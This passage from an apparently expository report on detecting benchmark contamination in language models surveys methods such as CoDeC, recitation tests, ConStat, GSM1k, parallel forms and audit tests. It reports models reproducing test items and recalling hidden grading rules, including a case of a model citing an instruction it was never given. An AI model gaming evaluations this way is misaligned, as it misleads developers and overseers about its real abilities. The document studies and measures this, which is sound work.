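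Zawalski and colleagues' own method, CoDeC, uses the benchmark's items as examples for each other:

1. Compute the average log-probability of an item's tokens when the model sees the item alone.
2. Put another item from the same benchmark in front of it and compute the average again.
3. Repeat for the other items, and report the percentage whose log-probability fell.

An example usually helps a model handle unfamiliar material by showing it the style and format. If the model already knows the benchmark, the example adds little and can disturb its recall. About 100 items are enough for a stable result.

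Across 13 models with public training data, CoDeC separated datasets that were in the training data from unseen ones with an AUROC of 99.9 per cent, calculated over whole datasets, compared with 75.7 per cent for plain loss. The comparison was somewhat easy, because the seen datasets were largely parts of training corpora, such as scientific papers, while the unseen ones included recent news and benchmarks. In a better test, the researchers fine-tuned four models on one dataset at a time, and the score for that dataset rose above 90 per cent in every case.

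CoDeC also detects training on rephrased data, which makes it attractive for testing distilled students. But it can't identify which items leaked, because a model fine-tuned on some MMLU questions also got a high CoDeC score on MMLU questions it had never seen. A student that trained only on a benchmark's official training split, or on a teacher's imitations of its questions, could get the same score as one that trained on the test questions. Zawalski and colleagues acknowledge that a high score doesn't prove that the dataset was in the training data. They interpret it as a sign that the model relies on patterns specific to that data, so CoDeC may be more useful as a warning of benchmark-specific gain than as a leak detector.

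The score also needs to be compared with others, because most unseen datasets score below 20 per cent but very varied ones can reach 60. Zawalski and colleagues treat anything above 80 per cent as a warning and recommend comparing several models on the same benchmark. For a distilled student, the natural comparison is the same model before distillation.

### Base models that recite the test

The most direct evidence of a leak is a model reproducing test questions word for word. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, a November 2026 study, researchers gave four public base models a few solved examples and a test question, then let them keep writing after they had answered. A base model continues the pattern with more questions, and the researchers checked whether those came from the test set.

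A test item counted as leaked only if the model wrote the complete question, all its options or accompanying text, and the reference answer, none of which had been in the input. The model's text could differ from the original in capitalization and spacing but not in wording. For HumanEval, the model had to reproduce the benchmark's own program, so a different correct solution didn't count. The table shows the percentage of items that leaked on 7 of the 20 benchmarks.

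| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview | MiMo-V2.5 | ERNIE-5.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 9.1 | 6.7 | 73.8 | 96.3 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 85.4 |
| GSM8K | 0.8 | 5.1 | 4.4 | 80.1 |
| GPQA main set | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 34.6 |
| MBPP | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 9.2 |
| MMLU | under 0.1 | under 0.1 | 0.5 | 6.9 |
| MATH-500 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

After answering one HumanEval problem, ERNIE wrote out the next four in test-set order and reproduced the original's misspelling of "example", which can't be a coincidence. The order test should also detect this kind of leak easily.

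Matches on WinoGrande can be misleading because its sentences come in pairs that differ in one word and have opposite answers. A model that sees one sentence can write the other without having trained on it. All four models "recited" 12.6 to 14.4 per cent of WinoGrande, but the researchers don't count these matches as evidence of a leak.

Low rates are harder to interpret. HumanEval+ has the same questions as HumanEval but different reference programs. ERNIE reproduced 98.8 per cent of the HumanEval+ questions, but only 6.1 per cent counted under the strict rule. A model may also have memorised an item but not written it before reaching the output limit. A model distilled from ERNIE might recite nothing, since little verbatim memory survives distillation.

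### What the Anti-Hack score measures

The same study recalculates every benchmark score with all leaked items marked wrong and calls the result the Anti-Hack score. ERNIE's average over the 20 benchmarks drops from 85.2 to 68.6, which moves it from first to last among the four models. On GSM8K, its score falls from 91.21 to 17.21 per cent.

Such a fall suggests that ERNIE can hardly do arithmetic, but the published figures imply something quite different. GSM8K has 1,319 test items:

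- ERNIE recited 80.1 per cent of them, or about 1,056, which leaves 263 that it didn't recite.
- It answered 91.21 per cent correctly, or 1,203 items.
- Its Anti-Hack score of 17.21 per cent means that 227 of those right answers were on items it didn't recite.
- The other 976 right answers were on recited items.

ERNIE was therefore right on 227 of 263 unrecited items (86 per cent) and 976 of 1,056 recited ones (92 per cent). The next table repeats the calculation for three other benchmarks and adds the range of the other models' reported scores, all as percentages. The MBPP figures are slightly less exact because the study reports the better of two prompt formats.

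| Benchmark | ERNIE, reported | ERNIE, Anti-Hack | ERNIE, recited items | ERNIE, unrecited items | Other three models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 91.2 | 17.2 | 92 | 86 | 72–85 |
| GPQA main set | 59.2 | 32.8 | 76 | 50 | 48–51 |
| OpenBookQA | 98.6 | 14.2 | 99 | 97 | 88–96 |
| MBPP | 92.6 | 83.6 | 98 | 92 | 72–77 |

The Anti-Hack score is a lower bound on what ERNIE would have scored without the leaks that the study detected. It is the score ERNIE would have had if it could not have solved any recited item without memorising it, which is very unlikely for GSM8K given how well ERNIE did on the rest. If ERNIE had also memorised the other 263 items, its score without any leaks could in principle be even lower.

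If the unrecited items were clean and as hard as the recited ones, 86 per cent would be a fair estimate of ERNIE's score without the leak, and the leak would account for about 5 of its 91 points. On GPQA, the same assumptions give an estimate of 50 per cent, with 9 points due to the leak. That estimate is plausible because it puts ERNIE level with the other three models. The gap between recited and unrecited items is also much larger on GPQA, at 26 points and nearly six standard errors, which makes sense because memorised answers help most on questions that a model would otherwise get wrong.

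But some of the unrecited items had probably leaked too. A model that recites four-fifths of a test set most likely trained on the whole file. Some of the remaining 263 may have leaked in a form that the strict rule doesn't count, and ERNIE may have memorised others without reciting them. Such undetected leaks would raise the 86 per cent figure and make the item-specific gain look too small.

Benchmark-specific gain could raise the figure as well. Training on more than a thousand GSM8K problems, with worked solutions, should make a model better at GSM8K problems in general. The MBPP results suggest that at least one of these effects is real. ERNIE scored 92 per cent on the items it didn't recite, at least 15 points above the other models' scores on the whole benchmark. ERNIE might be better at programming, but its reported score on HumanEval+, which has stricter checks, was almost the same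 as MiMo's.

Recited items may also be shorter or easier than the rest. An evaluator could correct for that by comparing other models' results on the same two groups of items, or by using the likelihood ratio test with difficulties estimated from those models. Neither correction would account for undetected leaks or benchmark-specific gain.

Another flaw in rankings based on Anti-Hack scores is that they penalise a model for how many items it recites rather than how much the leak helped. ERNIE loses 84 points on OpenBookQA even though it got 97 per cent of the unrecited items right. The calculation also deducts WinoGrande matches, which the researchers don't regard as leaks but which account for about a third of the 1.5 points DeepSeek's average loses.

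### Hidden rules in Kimi K3.1 Pro

An agent can reveal a leak by knowing grading rules it was never shown. For example, Terminal-Bench checks the agent's work with hidden tests. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeats an experiment by Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker that checked whether a model knew rules found only in the hidden tests. In one setting, the model solved the task normally. In the other, the researchers wrote the start of its reasoning so that it would list the instructions it had received. An automatic judge looked for hidden rules in both settings.

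Kimi K3.1 Pro stated at least one apparent hidden rule while solving 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 for its predecessor, Kimi K3. When listing its instructions, it did so on 34 of 66 tasks, compared with 6 for Kimi K3.

Some of these rules may be good guesses. In a task to harmonise a melody in the style of a Bach chorale, Kimi K3.1 Pro listed the four vocal ranges that the hidden test checks. Harmony textbooks give similar ranges, so the model might have learned them without seeing the test. Another case is harder to explain as a guess. While analysing radiation measurements from food, the model considered an extra correction that made physical sense, then rejected it on the grounds that its instructions forbade it. The instructions contained no such rule, and the model's answer fell within the range that the hidden test accepted.

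Schaeffer and Räuker's original study provides stronger evidence. They found hidden rules in 23.3 per cent of Kimi K3.1 Pro's attempts and in none of its predecessor's. When they edited a task to contradict one of the rules, the model still followed the old rule, although someone making a sensible guess would have followed the new instructions.

This kind of recall could spread through distillation. If a developer trains a student on Kimi K3.1 Pro's solutions, any hidden rules that appear in the teacher's reasoning become part of the student's training text.

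### Why OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified

Hidden tests also played a part in the retirement of SWE-bench Verified, one of the best-known programming benchmarks. It has 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. For each problem, the model receives a description of a fault and the code before the repair, and its solution must pass tests that it can't see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) gave two reasons for no longer reporting scores on it.

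The first was faulty tests. OpenAI had engineers review 138 problems that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent. Some tests required a particular implementation, such as a specific function name, and others checked for features, when these requirements were missing from the problem description. That is about 82 flawed problems, or 16 per cent of the benchmark. If no model could pass them honestly, the highest honest score would be about 84 per cent, compared with the best score at the time of 80.9 per cent.

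The second reason was contamination. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the details of each problem and had it question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns. Each of the three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. Gemini did so for one problem when given only its ID. GPT-5 had the answers and could have revealed them in its questions, so a second model checked the strongest cases for such leaks.

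Faulty tests and leaked solutions make each other worse. A model that has seen the original repair knows the function name that a faulty test requires, while an equally skilled model that hasn't seen it fails. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In its reasoning on one of them, it mentioned a parameter that the tests required but the description didn't, and correctly recalled that the parameter was added in version 4.1 of Django, a web framework. It apparently knew this from Django's release notes. A programmer might have known it too, so the example shows exposure to the project's history rather than to the benchmark itself.

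OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. The same questioning found fewer and milder signs of contamination there, and no model reproduced a complete repair. SWE-bench Pro also has a public part, so it could leak in the same way. OpenAI said it would keep investing in privately written tasks.

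## Parallel forms: fresh questions of equal difficulty

Privately written questions keep leaked answers out of future scores. They can also show how much a leak added to an old score, but only if they are as hard as the old questions. Examination boards face the same problem whenever they write next year's exam. They call two fully interchangeable versions of a test parallel forms.

### What makes two forms parallel

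Classical test theory, which is older than item response theory, splits an observed score X into a true score T and an error E:

X = T + E

The true score is the average a test taker would get over endless repetitions of the test, without learning or tiring. Two forms are parallel if every test taker has the same true score on both and the errors have the same variance. It then makes no difference which form anyone takes. Real forms often meet only a weaker condition:

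| Relationship | True scores | Error variance |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel | T₂ = T₁ | Equal |
| Tau-equivalent | T₂ = T₁ | May differ |
| Essentially tau-equivalent | T₂ = T₁ + c | May differ |
| Congeneric | T₂ = a + bT₁ | May differ |

A new form with half as many questions of the same kind is tau-equivalent to the old one, because its percentage scores are noisier but no lower on average. If every model scores 5 points lower on the new form, the two forms are essentially tau-equivalent. If strong models' scores drop more than weak models' scores, the forms may be congeneric.

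These distinctions determine what an evaluator needs to know to interpret a drop in a student's score. If the forms are at least tau-equivalent, the student's two scores are enough. If the forms differ by a constant, the evaluator also needs a clean model to measure that constant. If they are congeneric, the evaluator needs at least two clean models of different ability. On a multiple-choice benchmark, even a straight line may not fit the relationship between scores on the two forms, because models that only guess score 25 per cent on both and perfect models score 100 on both, however much harder one form is for the models in between.

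Equal averages are not enough, because the definition applies to every test taker, including a student that is unusually good at a topic one form favours.

### Building a form from a specification

Testing programmes start from a written specification that sets the number of items on each topic, the formats, the kind of reasoning each item should require, and the target difficulty and discrimination. Writers produce more items than the new form needs. The programme tries them out, often as unscored questions in a live examination, and picks a set that provides about as much information at each level of ability as the old form.

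Public benchmarks rarely come with such a specification, so an evaluator has to reconstruct it from the items and the developers' account of how they chose them. A new form of GPQA Diamond would need the same mix of subjects and the same filtering by expert checkers and non-specialists. Without that filtering, the new form would contain some easier questions, which raise scores, and more incorrect answer keys, which lower them. Nobody could say in advance which effect would be larger.

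### Equating with anchor items

Test forms are rarely equally hard, even when a programme builds them carefully, and equating corrects for the difference. In a common design, the new form repeats some items from the old one, called anchor items. The two groups of test-takers may differ in ability, and their results on the anchor items show by how much.

Suppose a programme has five anchor items. It fits the Rasch model separately to last year's and this year's test takers, setting the average ability of each group to 0.

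| Anchor item | Difficulty last year | Difficulty this year | This year, if item 4 leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.0 | −1.4 | −1.4 |
| 2 | −0.5 | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| 3 | 0.0 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | −1.9 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Average | 0.0 | −0.4 | −0.8 |

The items haven't changed, so if they look 0.4 units easier, this year's group must be 0.4 units more able. To put this year's results on last year's scale, the programme adds 0.4 to every ability and item difficulty, so a candidate at 0.3 moves to 0.7.

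If item 4 leaks and appears 2 units easier than it should, the average falls to −0.8, the correction doubles to 0.8, and the same candidate's ability estimate rises to 1.1, even if the candidate never saw the leaked item. On an item of difficulty 0.7, the programme would then estimate this candidate's chance of a right answer at 60 per cent instead of 50.

The leak also makes every new item look 0.4 units harder than it is. This hides inflation, because a student's poor result on the new form can be attributed to harder items. The programme could easily catch a single leaked item among the five anchors, since that item has shifted by 2.4 and the other four by 0.4. If most of the anchors had leaked, they would shift together, and the shift would look like higher ability. On a public benchmark, an evaluator can seldom be sure that any items are secure enough to use as anchors.

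Language models can also be used to link the two forms, by giving both in full to a set of reference models and comparing their results. This is practical because a model, unlike a person, does not tire or learn from the first test. The reference models must not have trained on the old form, or the correction will hide part of the student's inflation, just as a leaked anchor item would.

### The argument from a drop in score

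Evaluators often argue that a student's score fell on a new form, so its old score was inflated. The argument has four premises:

1. The drop is too large to be chance.
2. The new form covers the same content in the same format, and the evaluator ran and scored both forms in the same way.
3. The two forms are equally hard for a model that has been exposed to neither.
4. The student has not been exposed to the new questions, either directly or through its teacher.

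If all four hold, the forms differ only in the student's exposure to the old one, so exposure must explain the drop.

On a small benchmark, even a sizeable drop in score between forms could be due to chance. Suppose a student model scores 36 per cent on GPQA Diamond and then takes a parallel form with another 198 questions. The standard error of the difference is 4.8 points, so a drop of less than about 9 points could be luck. The evaluator can't reduce the standard error by comparing the student's answers question by question, because the two forms have different questions.

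Equal difficulty is the weakest premise. People judge difficulty badly, as NIST found with the question writers' labels on GPQA. Reference models allow an evaluator to replace it with a milder assumption, that changing the form costs clean models of similar ability as much as it would have cost the student without exposure. The evaluator then computes

excess drop = (student's old score − its new score) − (reference models' old score − their new score)

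Suppose the student scores 70 per cent on the old form and 58 per cent on the new one, while clean models that also score 58 on the new form scored 67 on the old one. The new form is evidently about 9 points harder for models at this level, so only 3 points of the student's 12-point drop are evidence of inflation.

Even a correctly measured excess drop reflects only item-specific gain. In the earlier example, the student's benchmark score rose by 14 points, of which 4 were item-specific, 6 benchmark-specific and 4 general. On a perfectly parallel form, the student would lose only the 4 item-specific points, even though the 6 benchmark-specific points are also inflation. The students trained on MuSR's murder mysteries would probably have lost nothing on a fresh set.

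### GSM1k

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) applied the argument on a large scale in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They commissioned GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems meant to match GSM8K and written without language models.

The researchers showed each writer three GSM8K problems that took the same number of steps to solve and asked for a new problem that took that many. The mix of step counts followed GSM8K's. Other people then solved each new problem without seeing the intended solution, and the researchers discarded the problem if the answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,419 passed this check, and 1,375 of those passed a further audit. The new problems tended to have slightly larger answers, which can make arithmetic harder for language models, so the researchers dropped another 170 to bring the distribution of answers closer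 to GSM8K's.

They made three checks of the match:

- People who looked for the one GSM1k problem among four from GSM8K succeeded 21.8 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 20.
- Fourteen people solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes. They averaged 4.07 from GSM8K and 4.36 from GSM1k.
- Two models whose training data predate GSM8K, GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, did about equally well on both sets.

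None of these checks is very sensitive. The odd-one-out result is 1.6 standard errors above chance, and timing 14 people could easily miss a 10 per cent difference in difficulty. The two old models are also so weak at arithmetic that they would fail most problems in either set, even if one set were clearly harder.

The worst models scored 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, a drop of roughly four standard errors for a model that solves about 60 per cent of the problems. Nearly all the Phi and Mistral models did worse on GSM1k, whatever their size, while the strongest models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic showed little or no drop. Some Claude models did slightly better on GSM1k, so it may be a little easier, in which case the drops understate the inflation. Phi-2 dropped by 6 points but still solved over half the new problems, about as many as a Llama 2 model more than 25 times its size,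 so most of its inflated GSM8K score reflected real ability.

Zhang and colleagues suggest two reasons why the strongest models' scores did not drop. Their developers may have filtered the data more carefully, or the models may reason well enough that memorisation adds nothing to their scores. The researchers favour the second reason because Mistral Large was the only model in its family without a drop, and Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. A strong model that can solve 95 per cent of the problems without having seen them can also gain at most 5 points from memorising them all, so the absence of a drop is no evidence that it hadn't seen GSM8K.

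To find out whether memorisation explained the drops, the researchers measured the probability each model assigned to the text of the GSM8K test set. Models that assigned it a higher probability tended to drop further, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. Llemma showed almost no drop, although its developers found a few GSM8K problems in its training data. Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL had one of the largest drops, although it assigned the test text a relatively low probability. Its developers trained it with a reward model built on synthetic step-by-step data, and Zhang and colleagues think the reward model may have passed on correct reasoning for GSM8K problems that never appeared in the training text. If so, information about the benchmark reached the model indirectly, as it can when a student model learns from a teacher.

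Later scrutiny weakened the headline result. In *Benchmark Inflation*, Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024) cite a largest drop of 13 per cent from an earlier version of the GSM1k paper, but the conference version reports 8 per cent. They also trained a small language model to distinguish the 50 GSM1k problems then public from GSM8K problems. It did slightly but significantly better than chance, so the two sets are not identical in style. The sets may also differ slightly in difficulty, which makes a drop of 2 or 3 points hard to interpret.

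Keeping a form secret is also difficult. To test commercial models, Zhang and colleagues had to send the GSM1k problems to the developers' servers, so they held back a few extra problems in case the others leaked. They promised to publish the whole set by June 2025. An evaluator can't assume that a student trained since then, or its teacher, had no exposure to GSM1k.

### ConStat

ConStat turns the comparison with reference models into a statistical test. Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024), in *ConStat*, define contamination by its result instead of its cause. A model is contaminated if it does better on a benchmark than its score on a similar set of questions would predict, given how other models do on both. The test has five steps:

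1. Run about 20 reference models on the benchmark and on the new questions, and add an imaginary model that guesses at random.
2. Sort the scores on each set separately. Pair the lowest score on one with the lowest on the other, the second lowest with the second lowest, and so on.
3. Draw a smooth curve H through these pairs. It converts a score on the new questions into the equivalent score on the benchmark.
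4. Compute δ = S_old − H(S_new), where S_old and S_new are the tested model's two scores.
5. Repeat the calculation many times with randomly redrawn sets of reference models and questions, to find how far δ could differ from zero by chance.

In the researchers' illustration, a model scores 60 per cent on the new questions. The curve converts this to 37 per cent on the original benchmark, which is harder. The model actually scores 72 per cent there, so δ is 35 points. Comparing 72 with 60 directly would give a difference of only 12 points.

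Examination boards use the same idea, called equipercentile equating, which treats two scores as equivalent if the same share of test takers falls below each. Because H can be nonlinear, it can handle forms that differ widely in difficulty for middling models but are equally hard for very weak and very strong ones.

To validate ConStat, Dekoninck and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 and Phi-2 models on half of a benchmark, either in its original wording or paraphrased, and used the other half to measure the true inflation. They generated the new questions with GPT-4 Turbo. ConStat detected 60 of the 61 contaminated models, missing only one with about 5 points of inflation. The best competing detector found about 70 per cent, even after it was tuned on questions known to be unseen. ConStat's estimates followed the true values closely (r² = 0.94). All 61 models had trained on benchmark material,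 so the experiment could not measure the rate of false alarms.

Dekoninck and colleagues then tested each reference model against the rest. Mistral 7B scored 39.0 per cent on GSM8K, about 8 points more than its performance on new questions predicted, and at least 4.5 points more at 95 per cent confidence. The Mistral family had also scored lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. The agreement is reassuring because people wrote the GSM1k questions, while a language model wrote the new questions that Dekoninck and colleagues used.

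The estimate, δ, is relative to the reference models, so if they are inflated too, it measures only the student's extra inflation. This makes the test conservative. The researchers consider it sufficient for choosing between models, but it isn't enough for a developer who wants to know how much distillation raised a student's skill, because a student as inflated as the reference models would have a δ of zero.

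### A rebuilt TruthfulQA

Haimes and colleagues tried to make the new questions so similar to the originals that no correction would be needed. They call the result a retro-holdout, a held-out set written after the benchmark is public. They rebuilt part of the common misconceptions category of TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular falsehoods.

For each new question, they drew an original at random and wrote one like it by hand. They imitated the original's sentence structure and avoided any fact or cultural reference from after the benchmark's release. Their guide even recommends including errors of the kinds found in the original. They accepted the set only when four tests failed to distinguish it from TruthfulQA:

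- Three models with training data from before TruthfulQA's release had to score about the same on both sets. The gaps were between 1 and 3 points, with margins of error of up to 8.
- A classifier trained to separate the two sets was right 53.7 per cent of the time, where chance is 50.
- People looking for the new question among two originals found it in 31.3 per cent of 230 attempts, where chance is 33.3.
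- The questions in each set had to be about as similar to each other in meaning as those in a random mixture of both.

On the rebuilt set, some of the 20 models tested scored up to 16 points lower than on the original. GPT-3.5 lost 13.1 points, GPT-4 lost 11.1 and Mistral 7B lost 8.5. Leading commercial models had large drops here but not on GSM1k. This may be because a strong model can work out an arithmetic answer without having seen the problem, whereas a question about a misconception depends on one fact that the model must already have learned.

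Passing the four tests means only that they found no difference, and the difficulty test could have missed a difference of several points. Haimes and colleagues explain why weak models' scores are a poor measure of difficulty. A primary school pupil might get the same mark on two mathematics papers, one ending with secondary school problems and the other with university problems, because the pupil can do neither. They tried to improve the old models' performance with worked examples and helpful prompts, but the problem remains. For example, if TruthfulQA's writers had used the best-known misconceptions first, the new questions would be more obscure, but only stronger models' scores would reveal the difference. Even so, difficulty alone is unlikely to explain a drop of 16 points, though it could explain a drop of 5.

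Some benchmarks cannot be rebuilt faithfully. TruthfulQA selected most of its other questions by discarding any that a version of GPT-3 answered correctly, and that version is no longer available. Parts of the rebuilt set also became public in January 2024, so Haimes and colleagues vouch for its use only with models whose training data is older than that.

### MaxxBench

Writing a new programming benchmark is expensive, so MaxxBench, which Gavin Lo and Justin Lo published in October 2026, alters existing tasks instead. Its tasks come from DeepSWE, a set of 113 long software tasks from the company Datacurve. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation, Datacurve wrote the tasks from scratch and never submitted the solutions to the software projects involved. Models therefore can't have learned the solutions from those projects' public history, as they could with SWE-bench Verified.

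MaxxBench changes the requirements or starting code of 89 of these tasks, for instance by demanding lower-case file names, and updates the solutions and tests to match. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated the comparison on two models:

| Model | Original tasks | Altered tasks | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 83.8 | 68.0 | 15.8 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75.8 | 62.5 | 13.3 |

The researchers take these drops as a sign that leading models may have overfitted to particular benchmarks. Both models' scores may be inflated by about 14 points, but the figures fit equally well if the altered tasks are simply about 14 points harder. An unusual extra requirement gives even a programmer who has never seen the original task one more thing to get wrong.

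Comparing the two models doesn't help, because their drops differ by only 2.5 points and the standard error of that difference is about 6 points. This standard error is based on four runs of each original task and two of each altered task, all treated as independent. Even a clear difference would show only that one model was more inflated than the other.

A reference model that finished training before DeepSWE appeared could show whether the altered tasks are harder. If it also lost 14 points, they would be harder, and if it lost 2, most of the drop in the other models would be inflation. The reference model would have to solve a good share of the original tasks, which may rule out older models. Alternatively, the evaluator could write some new tasks, keep them private, and alter them in the same ways. No model could have memorised the private originals, so any drop between them and their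 altered versions would come only from the added difficulty.

### Paraphrases, changed numbers and new questions

A new form can detect a student's reliance on a feature of a question only if the form changes that feature. The table applies this to the GSM8K problem in which ducks lay 16 eggs, the owner uses seven, and the rest sell for $2 each.

| New form | Example | What a drop can reveal | What it misses |
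|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | The same eggs and prices in other words | Memory of the exact wording | Answers learned from paraphrases |
| Changed numbers | 20 eggs, of which the owner uses eight | Memory of the answer, $18 | A memorised plan for this one problem |
| Changed requirement | The first five eggs sell at $2, the rest at $1 | Memory of the plan | Methods that work across the benchmark |
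| Newly written question | A different story with as many steps | All item-specific gain | Methods that work across the benchmark |

Paraphrased forms are the easiest to produce, and they are enough to expose a model that has only memorised text. The small models that Schaeffer and colleagues pretrained on copies of MATH solved almost nothing once the wording changed. Most distilled students are harder to expose because they may have trained on a teacher's paraphrases and worked answers. In the ConStat experiments on GSM8K, the models that paraphrases failed to expose had mostly trained on paraphrases or made only one pass over the data. For the models that paraphrases did expose, newly written questions gave an estimate of inflation that was on average 2.28 times as large as the estimate from paraphrases, so the paraphrases had missed more than half of the inflation.

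Changing the numbers is easy to automate. Zhang and colleagues describe work by Srivastava and colleagues, who rewrote benchmark problems as small programs that generate a new version for every evaluation, so a student can't memorise the answers. But all versions of a problem can be solved by the same method, and a student that has learned the method for each of 200 templates may do well on any version without being able to solve a problem outside those templates. Zhang and colleagues similarly criticise such programs for covering only a tiny part of the range of possible problems.

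Random numbers can also change the difficulty. If the ducks lay 1,847 eggs at $2.35 each, the reasoning is the same but the arithmetic is harder, so even a clean model may score lower. The program should keep answers about as large as the originals, as in GSM1k, and the evaluator should still run reference models on both versions. Many GPQA questions can't become templates because their answers depend on a fact, not a calculation.

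Newly written questions are therefore the best choice for measuring item-specific gain in a distilled student, though they cost the most and are the hardest to match in difficulty. No parallel form can separate benchmark-specific from general gain; doing so requires a different test of the same skill.

### When the teacher writes the new form

Writing questions by hand is slow, and GSM1k discarded more than two-fifths of what its writers produced. A developer might save effort by asking a strong model for the new questions. The student's own teacher is the worst choice, though often the obvious one, because it can hide inflation in three ways.

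If the teacher model writes the new questions, they may be too easy for the student. Dekoninck and colleagues warn that questions written by a model are probably easier for that model, so they don't trust ConStat's result for it. A student trained on thousands of the same model's texts is likely to share the advantage, since its training data has the same phrasing, common topics and usual solution methods. Suppose a student scores 62 per cent on a benchmark but would score only 50 on a fair form of equal difficulty, so its score is inflated by 12 points. If familiarity with the teacher's style adds 8 points to the student's score on the new form and nothing to the reference models' scores, the student scores 58 and the apparent inflation shrinks to 4 points.

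GSM8K may provide an actual case. Phi-2's score dropped by 6 points on GSM1k's human-written questions, but Dekoninck and colleagues found no significant inflation using questions from GPT-4 Turbo. Microsoft had trained Phi-2 partly on text from GPT-3.5, an earlier OpenAI model. This is only a hint, because the two studies used different settings and reference models, and the effect may have been too small for ConStat to confirm.

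The answer key can also favour the student. If the teacher has learned something false about chemistry, it will write that error into the key, and a student that learned the same error will get the mark. This advantage is an exception to Dekoninck and colleagues' argument that wrong keys in generated questions do little harm because they affect all models equally.

The supposedly fresh form may also contain exposed items, because a teacher that has memorised a benchmark may reproduce them.

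A developer can make the opposite mistake by keeping only the questions the teacher gets wrong. The student shares many of its teacher's weaknesses, so its score would drop further than an unrelated model's, even with no inflation. Haimes and colleagues found a similar effect in TruthfulQA, where two GPT-3 models did significantly better on the questions that the benchmark's makers had not filtered with GPT-3.

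The safest writers of fresh questions are people who haven't seen the student's training data. If they are too expensive, a developer can use two models from families unrelated to the teacher, have a person check the answer keys, and compute the student's excess drop separately for each model's questions. If the two results differ by more than chance would explain, the writer's style is affecting the comparison.

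## Audit tests: whether the gain shows on a different test of the same skill

A parallel form deliberately repeats the benchmark's format, topics and style, so a student model that has learned these does as well on it as on the benchmark. An audit test measures the same skill in another way, for example with open questions instead of four options, so it can expose gains specific to the benchmark. Education researchers have used audit tests since at least the 1980s, and their studies show what can go wrong with them.

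### The test a school district had dropped

Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, studied third-grade pupils in a large, poor American city district that published every school's results. Until 1986 the district used a commercial multiple-choice test (Test C), then switched to a similar one (Test B). In 1990 the researchers gave pupils in randomly chosen classrooms a second test in addition to the district's own. Some took a parallel form of Test B, and some took Test C. Others took a new test that covered the content of Test B with open questions and with multiple-choice questions that could have several right answers.

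The table shows how far the typical pupil's score fell below the same pupils' score on the district's test, in months of schooling.

| Second test | Mathematics | Reading | Vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel form of Test B | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Test C, which the district had dropped | 7 | 0 | 2 |
| New test in other formats | 7 | 3 | – |

In mathematics, the pupils who took Test C scored at the 67th national percentile on the district's test but only at the 51st on Test C. An investigator who used only the parallel form would have found no inflation.

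The parallel form also served as a check on effort. Pupils had no reason to do well on the researchers' tests, and low effort could have lowered their scores even without inflation. Their scores on the parallel form hardly fell, so low effort probably doesn't explain the seven-month drop, although practice from the district's test may have offset some of its effect. The new test's formats were harder for everyone, so the researchers also gave it to pupils in two other districts that didn't prepare for Test B and used those results to adjust for difficulty, much as an evaluator would use reference models.

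In mathematics, the district's median school scored a grade equivalent of 3.7 on Test B in 1987, when the test was new, and 4.3 in 1990. Each 0.1 is one month, so the score rose by six months. On Test C in 1990, converted to norms of about the same date as Test B's, the median school scored 3.7. Schools were doing about as well on an unfamiliar test in 1990 as they had in 1987, which suggests that most of the six-month rise was score inflation. The comparison is rough because the two tests have different content and their norms come from different national samples.

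The reading results fit this pattern less well. Scores on Test B hardly rose after 1987, so there was little gain to inflate, and pupils did about as well on Test C. *Source of Lake Wobegon*, which disputes that high stakes inflate scores, objects that the district and its tests are unidentified. The researchers had promised confidentiality, and another district withdrew weeks before testing because it feared the political risk. The objection still holds because outsiders can't check whether Test C covered topics that the schools had good reason to stop teaching. The results also come from a single grade in one district.

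### Kentucky and the national test

A national test can serve as an audit of a state test. Kentucky's state test, KIRIS, carried high stakes in the 1990s. Teachers stood to share millions of dollars in bonuses, and weak schools could face outside intervention, Education Week reported. White (1997), in *Ky. Test Scores Up as KIRIS Criticism Lingers*, describes gains in every subject in elementary, middle and high schools. In RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores* (1998), Koretz and Barron compared KIRIS gains with those on the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) to investigate how much of the improvement was real. RAND's *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* later made the same comparison for Texas.

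The two tests use different scales, so points on one can't be subtracted from points on the other. Researchers commonly divide each gain by the standard deviation of pupils' scores on that test. If scores rise by 0.5 standard deviations on a state test and 0.2 on the national test, about 60 per cent of the state gain did not carry over. For language models, the standard deviation of scores among a set of reference models can be used instead.

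An audit can also mislead if schools exclude more pupils from one round of testing than from another. Kentucky's average in fourth-grade reading on NAEP rose from 211.6 in 1994 to 217.5 in 1998. Wise, who analysed the results, reported that this 5.9-point gain was statistically significant, with a standard error of 2.1. But over the same period, the share of pupils whom schools excluded because of disability or limited English rose from 3.9 to 8.9 per cent. If the extra 5 per cent would have scored 40 points below the rest, including them would have lowered the 1998 average by 2 points, and the remaining gain of 3.9 points would not have been significant.

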